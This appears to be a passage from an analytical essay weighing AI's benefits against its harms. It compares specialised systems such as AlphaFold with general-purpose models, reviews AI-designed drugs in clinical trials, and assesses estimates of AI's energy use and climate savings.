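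Forecasts of extreme weather matter most because they save lives. Earlier in 2026, meteorologists led by Zhang found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply that such comparisons are unfair because the AI model predicts the average outcome, which will nearly always be milder than a record, while the physics model predicts one possible outcome.

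Wessel and colleagues instead compared whole sets of forecasts for 2022, using two AI systems from Google DeepMind. Of the local heat records that year, 39 to 45 percent were hotter than every one of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the better AI system. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts missed about as few records as the AI system, but the AI systems still did better on fuller measures of accuracy. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it is not evidence about storms like Hans.

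The thousandfold energy saving also needs a qualification, because ECMWF can't switch off the physics-based system and run only AIFS. AIFS gets its starting picture of the atmosphere from that system, and it learned from historical records that similar physics models helped to produce. Still, it is hard to think of anyone AIFS has harmed.

### Specialised systems that do harm

Specialised systems also cause much of the present harm that Hanna and Bender list, including wrongful arrests.

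In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his old driving licence photo to a blurred security camera image. The police held him for about 30 hours. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition result alone.

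From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay sums they could not afford. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, but the algorithm helped determine which families faced them.

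In hiring, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle an American government lawsuit alleging that its software had automatically rejected more than 200 qualified applicants for being too old. The software seems to have applied a simple age limit that somebody had typed in. Amazon's problem was subtler, because its experimental recruiting tool learned to discriminate. The tool was trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and began marking down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it and says its recruiters never used it to judge candidates.

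None of these systems needed a gas turbine or a chatbot, and they would pass most of the tests that AlphaFold passes, yet they harmed people or would have. The difference was in who suffered from a mistake and whether anyone could correct it in time. If AlphaFold gets a protein wrong, a biologist may waste some weeks in the laboratory, though the software will often have given the prediction a low confidence score. Robert Williams had not chosen to use the software that misidentified him and could not correct its mistake before the police came to his house. The Swedish screening system also makes judgements about people, but a radiologist reads every scan and researchers compared the system's mistakes with those of the ordinary method, whereas the Dutch parents had no comparable protection.

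Specialised tools can also be misused. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Protein design tools do the reverse, producing a sequence for a protein that the user describes. This is useful for designing vaccines, but it might also help someone design a toxin. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶, so officials evidently thought a biology model could be worth watching even if it was trained with a thousandth of the computation.

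Epoch AI found that fewer than 3 percent of the biology models in its dataset have any safeguards against misuse, though the most capable ones tend to have more. Most of the models are free to download, so their developers can't take them back. This is a future risk rather than a present harm, but it means specialised AI has its own tradeoff. Free access let scientists everywhere use AlphaFold's structures, but it would also let someone use a design tool to make a poison.

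A narrower form of Hao's argument still holds. AlphaFold alone is enough to prove that useful AI doesn't have to come with polluted neighbourhoods, traumatised moderators and teenagers confiding in chatbots. But these successes can't refute the no-substitute premise, which is about the benefits of advanced general-purpose AI. AlphaFold, the Swedish software and AIFS each learned from a large archive of examples with known answers: solved structures, past mammograms and more than forty years of weather. Amodei hopes for an AI that would choose its own experiments and invent new ways to measure things, and nobody has an archive of the right answers to those problems.

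## Whether specialised AI could replace the push for general AI

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, once hoped AI would develop roughly as Hao thinks it should have. In August 2025 he told The Guardian that he would have liked to keep AI in the lab for longer and use it on problems such as curing cancer, as Crouse (2025) reports in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. He explained the plan more fully in an April 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram.

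In his ideal world, the best scientists would have built AGI together, in a project like the physics laboratory CERN, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take a decade or even two longer. People wouldn't have had to wait that long for benefits, because researchers could meanwhile have built many single-purpose systems like AlphaFold and used them to look for cancer cures, new materials and new energy sources.

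Hao objects to the pursuit of AGI itself, whereas Hassabis only wanted it to go more slowly. His specialised systems would also have used general methods that researchers were developing for AGI, so both kinds of work would have continued together.

Hassabis's explanation of why this didn't happen is partly technical. Researchers had expected to need up to three more breakthroughs before a machine could handle language and abstract ideas. In fact, they needed only the transformer, a type of neural network invented at Google, and some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Several labs had such chatbots but hadn't released them because they made things up. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and its popularity started what Hassabis calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race". Rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure.

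He also sees advantages in the faster path. Progress is quicker, and the public can use AI that is only three to six months behind what the labs have. People can get used to it in small steps, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. Only the quicker progress has much to do with cures. The other advantages help society adapt to general-purpose AI, and adapting would have been less urgent if the technology had stayed in the lab.

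The number of deaths caused by taking the slower path depends mainly on what share of AGI's medical benefits specialised systems would provide in the meantime. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 7,500 deaths for each day of delay, getting AGI ten years later would lead to about 27 million deaths. If specialised systems could provide half of those benefits from the start, the figure would be about 14 million. Hassabis did not estimate that share.

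### The same idea from people who fear extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, propose a similar alternative in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They accept that a superintelligence on humanity's side could cure diseases far sooner, but they don't expect it to be. They therefore think sick people have better odds with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI that speeds up ordinary medical research. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die too soon, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. This part of their case is much weaker, because nobody has been revived this way.

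Even if it led to 27 million deaths, the slower path would save lives overall by lowering the risk of killing all eight billion people by more than about a third of a percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares think the reduction would be far larger. For someone who sees no risk of extinction, the choice depends entirely on what specialised AI can do.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes a less restrictive proposal in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He would forbid only superintelligence and systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and very capable. AlphaFold would be allowed because it is narrow, and so would a chatbot that answers questions without acting on its own. He calls such systems Tool AI and expects them to provide almost everything people want from AI. In his view, the world already has plenty of talented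 biologists and physicists, and AI should give them better tools. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost".

Aguirre's plan would also leave many present harms in place. A ban on superintelligence would not have stopped Grok from generating fake images of strangers undressed, for example. Aguirre expects Tool AI to bring scams, deepfakes, addictive content and the loss of many jobs, and proposes separate laws to deal with them.

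### What general-purpose models can now do

The case for relying on specialised AI was stronger when general-purpose models were worse at science. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's user community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

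Claude, which also writes emails and computer programs, produced a proof about prime numbers that no system built only for mathematics had managed. It is now very hard to argue that general-purpose models are a distraction from serious science, though success in mathematics doesn't establish that they will be as good at medicine.

In a conversation published earlier in 2026, Hassabis and Manyika discussed the difference between solving problems and finding them. Hassabis said that AI was not yet creative enough to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He thought doing so was much harder than solving a difficult problem. He suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Claude proved a conjecture that Riemann had come up with. Some of the discoveries that Amodei hopes for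 would require noticing a possibility that nobody had considered, as when biologists finally saw what CRISPR could do.

Some defenders of general AI expect agents that can do many kinds of work to improve health more than AlphaFold will, even if the agents aren't brilliant at biology, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925, for example, would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners' magnets need liquid helium and other industries first had to build large plants to produce it. For the same reason, these defenders doubt that better medical AI alone could cure cancer. They add that the abilities that make general agents useful also make them dangerous, so removing the danger would mean losing some of the benefit.

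This is a good reason not to expect too much from specialised AI. But it also makes a cure within a decade less likely, because even very capable agents would first have to help build the factories, supply chains and hospitals. And the industries behind the MRI scanner developed without any machine that could do every job. Specialised systems for materials, manufacturing and energy, which Hassabis also wanted, might improve the wider economy too, though they would leave more of the work to people than general AI would.

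### The end of the AlphaFold team

DeepMind has moved away from the approach that produced AlphaFold. On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Most of the original authors had moved to other work within the previous year, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its AI for Science team, said the strategy for nine years had been to pursue grand challenges with concrete goals, but that it "has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based tools that help scientists with many kinds of problem and may eventually automate parts of their research.

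The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* offers two interpretations of the breakup. One is that AlphaFold had done its job, so its makers were free to do something else. The other is that DeepMind, the lab best known for deep science, has joined the same race as everyone else and is losing its best people to rivals.

Biologists outside the company who spoke to Scientific American favoured the first interpretation. Debora Marks, whose group at Harvard did some of the work that led to AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" The database and the prediction server are still available. DeepMind has also let academic researchers use AlphaFold 3's trained model, and independent groups have built their own versions. John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, doubted that the team's breakup would slow their work.

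John Jumper's career fits the second interpretation better. He led AlphaFold's development, but earlier in 2026 he and his colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, a Google team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI that writes software, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Adler and a third member of the AlphaFold team are joining him. Moult named several important protein problems that remain unsolved, so a lack of work in biology doesn't explain Jumper's move to coding tools.

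Money may have influenced DeepMind's change of strategy. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Hassabis's decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside the company. A tool based on Gemini has many more potential customers than a protein predictor. The change therefore shows what DeepMind's managers expect to work or to sell, but it isn't a scientific finding that general-purpose tools are better.

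Both interpretations are probably partly right. Some of the team stayed in specialised science, moving to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet, Google's parent, created to build on AlphaFold. Counting how many made these moves and how many went to Gemini would settle much of the disagreement.

A week after the report, Hassabis, who had wanted more AlphaFolds, gave up the day-to-day management of DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic. He now spends more of his time on drug discovery, while someone else runs Gemini. In his message to staff, which Google published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he says it is time for AI to prove its "unequivocal value" and suggests curing diseases like cancer as the best way to do it.

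### Why cancer is harder than mathematics

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked sick people whether they want to risk everyone's lives for a cure. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that raises a woman's risk of breast cancer to one in four by the age of 40. Surgeons removed her ovaries because of it when she was 35. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she explained why she nevertheless hopes for slower AI progress.

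She argues that AI does best where it can produce unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happens. Chess is an example. Hassabis told Abram how AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned the game from the rules alone. It began with random moves and played about 100,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained a new version on the results, and repeated the process 16 or 17 times. Hassabis once watched this happen in a single day, when he could still just about compete with the program at lunchtime and by dinner it was better than the world champion.

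Nobody can treat the same cancer patient 100,000 times to find out which drug works. Data on cancer are finite and come from experiments and clinical trials that can go only as fast as living bodies respond. Doctors can't ethically try whatever they like on patients, and even good data give an imperfect picture of what goes wrong inside a cell. Pierson lists mathematics among the fields that resemble chess, and a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it in Lean. The Riemann proof, released five months after her essay, supports her distinction.

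Hassabis uses a similar test to choose scientific problems for AI. He looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a simulator that can produce more, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding suited AI because a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes and biologists had already solved many structures. Cancer meets the first condition, but it has no good simulator, and the best measure of a treatment's success, how long patients live, can take years to observe.

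Hassabis hopes to fill that gap with a simulated cell. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact. The next stage might be to model a longer chain of interactions, then a complete yeast cell, and perhaps one day a whole organism. Scientists could then do most of their experiments on a computer and use the laboratory to confirm the results. The simulator would be a specialised system, and it would answer much of Pierson's objection. But Hassabis has had the idea for more than twenty years, and predicting how pairs of molecules interact is still far from simulating a cell.

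Pierson also argues that researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe the analysis they want in plain English and AI carries it out, and one of them recently made a medical discovery with its help. This is evidence for general-purpose models, since AlphaFold can't write code, but also evidence against hurrying to build new ones, because a pause would not take the existing models away from her students.

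Generality can even make a model less useful to medicine. When Anthropic released Fable 5, one of its most capable models, it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared someone might use the answers to develop a bioweapon. Anthropic said this was temporary, but Pierson points out that it made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. A few days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it down completely. A newer version is now on the market.

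A defender of rapid AI development could reply that a more intelligent AI would learn more from the same limited data, choose better experiments and, as Amodei expects, find drugs that work well enough to need shorter trials. This is reasonable, and the record of AI-designed drugs gives a first idea of how much AI helps.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

An analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 counted 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Sixty had completed the first phase of testing and only eight had completed the second. Other counts are higher because people disagree about how much AI must be involved in a drug's development for it to qualify. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

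The tracker also gives the FDA's figures for how drugs in general progress through trials. The last column below applies them to 117 drugs that start together.

| Phase | People tested | Usual length | Share that moves on | Left from 117 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% | 82 |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% | 27 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | 7 or 8 |

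At ordinary rates, seven or eight of these drugs would get through all three phases. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2 and changed nothing else, about 14 to 16 would. This great improvement would come from better drugs, without faster trials. The three phases alone take roughly two to seven years, so even a perfect drug designed by an AI today would probably not reach most patients before 2029.

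Phase 2 is the most informative stage so far because it is the first real test of whether a drug works. About 70 percent of all drugs fail there, including AI-designed drugs from BenevolentAI and Recursion, according to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*. Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a more encouraging case. Its developers call it the first drug in trials for which AI both identified the target in the body and designed the molecule, as Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* reports. In 2025, they published positive results from an early phase 2 trial. They also said the drug needs longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

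The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulations, so people disagree about whether AI discovered it. An approval won't show how much AI contributed.

AlphaFold's contribution is also hard to isolate. Abram told Hassabis that she had struggled to find an available drug whose development AlphaFold had sped up. He replied that some such drugs were in trials and he hoped to see dozens within a few years. Isomorphic had 18 or 19 drug programmes at the time. In February, its cancer drugs had still been in preclinical testing, and it hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

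We can't learn much from any of this about the newest general-purpose models, because a drug that had finished phase 2 by 2026 began development years earlier, before those models existed. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, only this year, and any drug that researchers find with it will take years to finish phase 2. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Ray Dogum, the chief editor of Drug Discovery Online, lists the arrival of Anthropic and OpenAI in biotechnology among the year's main developments, but he is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years.

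Pierson has been right so far that trials are the slow part of medicine. Her argument also applies to specialised AI, though, since Isomorphic's drugs must go through the same trials as anything Claude helps to find. Slow trials are a reason to doubt promises of quick cures, but they don't show which kind of AI will find better ones.

### What the two kinds of AI share

Specialised and general AI share methods, which makes it harder to choose one over the other. Hassabis says he became convinced that AlphaGo's methods were ready for scientific problems such as protein folding when the DeepMind program beat a Go champion in 2016. He now thinks that Gemini needs AlphaGo's ability to search through possible moves and plan ahead. Specialised systems also make general-purpose models cheaper to build. DeepMind's AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to do the arithmetic that neural networks run on,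 and Hassabis says that even a 5 percent gain would save a lot of money, because companies spend tens of billions of dollars on training.

Specialised AI shares methods with general AI but doesn't need the present race to build it. AlphaFold 2 won the CASP protein-structure prediction contest in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Advances in general-purpose models may well improve the next protein model, as the transformer improved earlier ones, but biologists can use a published method without building another data centre like Colossus.

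Chips are not the main obstacle either. AlphaFold 2 was trained on 64 chips, so a hundred projects that size would need 6,400. At one kilowatt per chip, they would draw 6.4 megawatts, about 4 percent of what the first substation in Memphis supplies to xAI. Even if the new projects were ten times as large, they would need less than half of that supply.

Specialised AI for science depends more heavily on the industry's money. Google could afford to give AlphaFold away because its other products earned revenue. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in science and engineering. He said working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest, but Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind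 CEO role*). Other funding exists. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in 2026, and ECMWF, a public body, built its own weather model.

Skilled AI researchers are harder to find than chips. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). At least three in five joined companies that make general-purpose models. These companies are competing for the people who could build the next AlphaFold, though some may do science there, as Jumper might at Anthropic.

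Slowing the race to build general AI could free some of the people working on it for specialised work, or it could shrink the profits that pay for that work. Governments could act without knowing which would happen. While the argument about general AI continues, they could pay scientists to create more data archives like the one AlphaFold was trained on, and fund small teams to build models with them. The archives would also be useful for general models such as Claude and Gemini.

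## Whether AI's climate benefits justify its energy use

Most versions of the tradeoff claim compare unlike things, such as a neighbour's asthma and a future cure for cancer. Climate change is the clearest case because researchers can estimate both the harm and the promised benefit in tonnes of greenhouse gas. Data centres cause emissions, and AI might help people cut emissions elsewhere.

In 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt whether the world could meet its climate goals as well as AI's energy needs. Schmidt was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he chairs. He answered that the world would miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky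 Bet on AI and Climate Change*, replied that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies.

Schmidt's reason for giving up on the goals doesn't support his bet. Extra emissions still do harm after the world has missed a climate target, because missing it by more is worse. And if the obstacle is poor organisation, more capable AI may not remove it. The bet could still be a good one, depending on how much AI emits and how much it could reduce emissions.

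### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Spencer and Singh expect data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

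Much of the energy data centres use has nothing to do with AI, since they also store files and stream video. Data centres built to train and run AI models should use about 465 TWh in 2030, about half of the total for all data centres and more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a talk based on the same work, Kauf (2026) put the growth of conventional data centres over those years at only 40 percent.

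AI's exact share of tech companies' energy use is uncertain because the companies don't publish it. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi, a critic of the industry, notes that Meta, Microsoft and Google have all named AI as a main cause of their growing energy use but give no figure for AI alone (Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*).

Ordinary chatbot answers are not the main reason for the growth. Spencer and Singh calculate that if people replaced every internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of data centres' current use. The energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling at least tenfold each year. But making a video, or setting an agent to work on a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. The IEA's projections depend on people doing much more of both.

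Generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5 percent of all emissions from burning fuel, according to *AI and climate change*, part of the IEA's 2025 analysis. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects around 350 million tonnes in 2035. These figures exclude emissions from making the chips and buildings. The share is small, but data centres, road transport and aviation are among the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to grow until 2030.

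### How researchers estimated the savings

The most optimistic prominent estimate comes from the economist Nicholas Stern and seven co-authors, most of whom work for the consultancy Systemiq. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) covers three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's emissions. It estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035, while data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. This unit counts other gases, such as methane, as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

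| Sector | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | forecast supply and demand, and get more power from wind and solar |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | make alternative proteins tastier and cheaper |
| Cars | 0.5 to 0.6 | fill shared cars, and help develop cheaper batteries |

For the low-carbon products, they worked out the savings in four steps:

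1. They rated each product on its cost, its appeal and how easily people can get it, using a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green.
2. They combined the ratings into a score, with weights that partly reflected experts' opinions about what matters most in each sector.
3. They placed the score on an S-shaped curve, based on how similar technologies had spread in the past. Sales start slowly, speed up and then level off.
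4. They gave the product better ratings for a world with more AI, and read off how much larger its market share would be in 2035.

The researchers assume the size of AI's effect in step 4 of this calculation. If they judge that AI will improve the taste of plant-based cheese, the curve converts that judgement into projected sales, but it doesn't test whether the cheese will taste better.

This matters most for food, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the low and high totals. Without the extra AI, Stern and colleagues expect alternative proteins to have 8 to 14 percent of the market in 2035. In their most ambitious scenario the share is 27 to 50 percent, because AI has made every kind of alternative as cheap as the meat or dairy product it replaces. Even without food, the savings would be 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes, still more than the highest estimate for data centres.

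The electricity estimate is therefore the more important one, but it is doubtful. Stern and colleagues assume that AI can raise the output of a given set of solar panels and wind turbines by up to 20 percent. AI can't increase the wind or sunlight that reaches them, so much of the gain would have to come from power that is now wasted because the grid can't use it when it is generated. A grid that wastes 5 percent of its wind power could gain only about 5 percent by using all of it.

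Stern and colleagues also left out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. They did not count ways AI might increase emissions outside data centres either, such as by helping oil companies find more oil. But they also left out more than half of the economy, where AI might reduce emissions too. Their upper figure for data centre emissions is more than three times what the IEA expects even if AI spreads quickly, so they were not trying to hide those emissions.

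The IEA's own estimate of the savings is lower. It calculated that if whole sectors adopted existing uses of AI, such as heating controls that cut a building's energy use by around 10 percent, this would save 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035. That is about four times its main projection for data centres' emissions. But it wrote that there was "currently no momentum" that would ensure such wide adoption, and that the savings might be marginal. Rebound effects could even cancel them, for instance if self-driving cars drew people away from trains and buses.

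The 2026 update gives the potential saving in energy instead of emissions. It estimates a saving of 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) in 2035, or about 3 percent of the energy the world's consumers use now. Spencer and Singh also estimate how much energy people would use if AI made the economy grow faster, an effect the earlier comparisons left out.

| Effect on world energy demand in 2035 | Exajoules |
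|---|---|
| Data centres, including work unrelated to AI | +2.5 to +6 |
| Faster economic growth due to AI | +6 to +19 |
| Wide adoption of existing AI applications | −13.5 |

Adding the three rows gives anything from a saving of 5 exajoules to an increase of about 12. Spencer and Singh advise against adding them, because the evidence for the first row is much firmer than the evidence for the other two. The extra energy use in the second row isn't purely a drawback, since it would come from people being richer. But it does mean that nobody can say with confidence whether AI will raise or lower the world's energy use overall.

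Their explanation for the slow arrival of the savings weakens the tradeoff claim. The energy companies they surveyed most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier. Only 10 to 15 percent of the world's gas meters are smart meters, so data that AI could learn from is missing. In many countries, utilities earn a guaranteed return on physical equipment, which gives them a reason to build a new power line even where software would do the job more cheaply. Building more data centres would not add smart meters or change how utilities earn money, so slower growth in data centres would do little to delay most of these savings. Chatbots might help with digital skills, as they have for Pierson's students, but existing chatbots can already do that.

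### Bicycles and rockets

Hao's comparison of bicycles and rockets applies most directly here. In an interview that Joshi quotes, Hao used it to reject the idea that people must accept the most environmentally damaging form of AI to get any benefit from it.

David Rolnick has made the same objection, though he believes AI can be useful. He co-founded Climate Change AI, the project that Hao praised at MIT, and led a 2019 paper on many ways machine learning could help with climate change. He wrote on social media that he was tired of hearing that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. His reason was that the systems that help are generally very different from the ones that use the energy, so "we can have the former without the latter."

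The IEA largely agrees with them about the technology. Spencer and Singh report that the models used to run factories and power grids are often small and trained on specific data, and typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models. Wind forecasting, for example, does not need a chatbot, and in Chile an AI system that forecasts the wind up to 15 percent more accurately than the previous standard has helped the grid use more wind power. Spencer and Singh name frontier models as the main cause of data centres' growing electricity use. The electrical equipment company Schneider Electric, whose projections Joshi cites, expects generative AI in 2030 to use 6 to 14 times as much electricity as older kinds of AI.

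The two kinds partly overlap. Spencer and Singh point out that the transformer has also improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and that methods from image generators are helping robots recognise objects. Researchers and grid operators are also starting to use large language models to work through data and documents. This weakens Rolnick's point about the future more than his point about the present, because methods already published will remain available.

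### What Joshi counted

Joshi tested the objection by checking which kinds of AI the industry and its supporters give as examples. In September and October 2025 he reviewed eight prominent sources that present AI as good for the climate: four from Microsoft or one of its directors, one from Google, two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, and the paper by Stern and colleagues. He identified 154 separate claims that some use of AI reduces emissions, and recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited for each.

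He classed 150 of the claims, or 97 percent, as about "traditional" AI. Only four concerned consumer tools such as ChatGPT, all from a document Microsoft published in 2023. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55 percent faster, which doesn't show a measured cut in emissions.

His category of traditional AI also includes claims about generative AI with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on the reports of the UN's climate panel, and 17 claims for which the type of AI was unclear. Even if all 17 involved consumer chatbots, traditional AI would still account for 86 percent of the claims.

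A more serious limitation is that he counted claims instead of adding up the tonnes of emissions saved. A billion-tonne saving from better power grids and a 5 percent fuel saving at one cruise line each count as one. If one of the four remaining claims described an enormous saving, the consumer tools could account for far more than 3 percent of the total savings. Nothing in those four claims suggests this, but the count alone can't rule it out.

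Joshi also classified the evidence cited for the 154 claims. Of these, 26 percent cited published academic papers, 29 percent cited companies' own websites or reports, 8 percent cited other sources, such as news media or unpublished papers, and 36 percent cited nothing. Describing 74 percent of the claims as unproven presumably means counting every claim that didn't cite a published academic paper, which doesn't measure how many are false. A company that reports a lower fuel bill without citing a journal may be telling the truth, and a published paper may contain only a simulation.

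Some of the citations are still very poor. The IEA's claim about the cruise line Carnival rests on a website that names no human authors. For years Google said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based the estimate on its experience with clients. Stern and colleagues also criticise the study by Google and BCG because it wasn't peer-reviewed and an AI company helped produce it.

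Google exaggerates the climate benefit of its AI solar tool, but it is right that the tool prevents more emissions than it causes. The tool studies images of roofs to estimate how much solar power they could produce. Google estimates that the American installations it supported in 2024 will prevent about 6 million tonnes of emissions over their lifetimes, 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes from running the tool that year. Joshi objects that most of the buyers might have installed panels anyway. He is right, but even if the tool was decisive for only one installation in 1,000, it would still prevent about 6,000 tonnes, six times what it emitted. However, the tool is one of the specialised systems that Hao compares to bicycles, so its success doesn't help to justify a frontier model.

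Joshi says on his website that six advocacy groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., supported his work. Their support doesn't make his counts wrong, and he has published the data behind them, while Stern and colleagues have not made theirs openly available. But his conclusions go further than his evidence. He calls the idea that AI brings a net climate benefit "utterly implausible", although he did not examine the models that produced the large totals. Stern and colleagues wrote that AI could bring three sectors 36 percent closer to an ambitious path for reducing their emissions, but Joshi describes them as predicting a 36 percent reduction in global emissions, which would be a much larger change.

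### Why subtracting the totals settles little

If AI saves 1,400 million tonnes of emissions in 2035 and data centres emit 350 million, as in the IEA's figures, the net saving is 1,050 million tonnes. This would be a good argument against abolishing every kind of AI, which few people want to do.

Suppose, as an illustration, that small specialised systems produce all of the savings and 30 million tonnes of the emissions, and that large general-purpose models produce the other 320 million:

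| | Saved | Emitted | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small systems | 1,400 | 30 | 1,370 |
| Large models | 0 | 320 | −320 |
| Both together | 1,400 | 350 | 1,050 |

The combined total is still excellent, but the large models make the climate outcome worse. If 400 million tonnes of the savings came from the large models instead, those savings would more than offset the models' emissions. The total would be 1,050 million tonnes in both cases, so no one can judge from it whether the large models are worth building.

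A useful estimate would measure the emissions that large models save and smaller ones could not. Joshi found no case in his eight sources of a consumer chatbot causing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. But he stopped collecting sources in October 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then. In April 2026, Spencer and Singh described how grid operators use language models, but they did not estimate how many tonnes of emissions this saved.

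Such savings would be hard to document even if they were large. If an engineer uses Claude to finish the plan for a wind farm a month early, the wind farm's owner will record the electricity it produces, but probably nobody will record how much of that was due to Claude. A lack of documented savings is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims about generative AI, but it doesn't prove that the savings are zero.

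Defenders of large models could also drop the climate argument and point to other benefits. Few people expect hospitals to offset their emissions, because hospitals do other good. If general-purpose models help to cure diseases, that might justify their emissions even if they do nothing for the climate. This argument is more honest than crediting ChatGPT with the benefits of wind-forecasting models, but it depends on medical evidence that is still limited.

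### Whether Schmidt's bet is a good one

Schmidt was betting on what AI will do in future, which none of these counts and estimates cover. The IEA's estimate of savings leaves out any breakthrough that AI might make. New technology would certainly help. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage.

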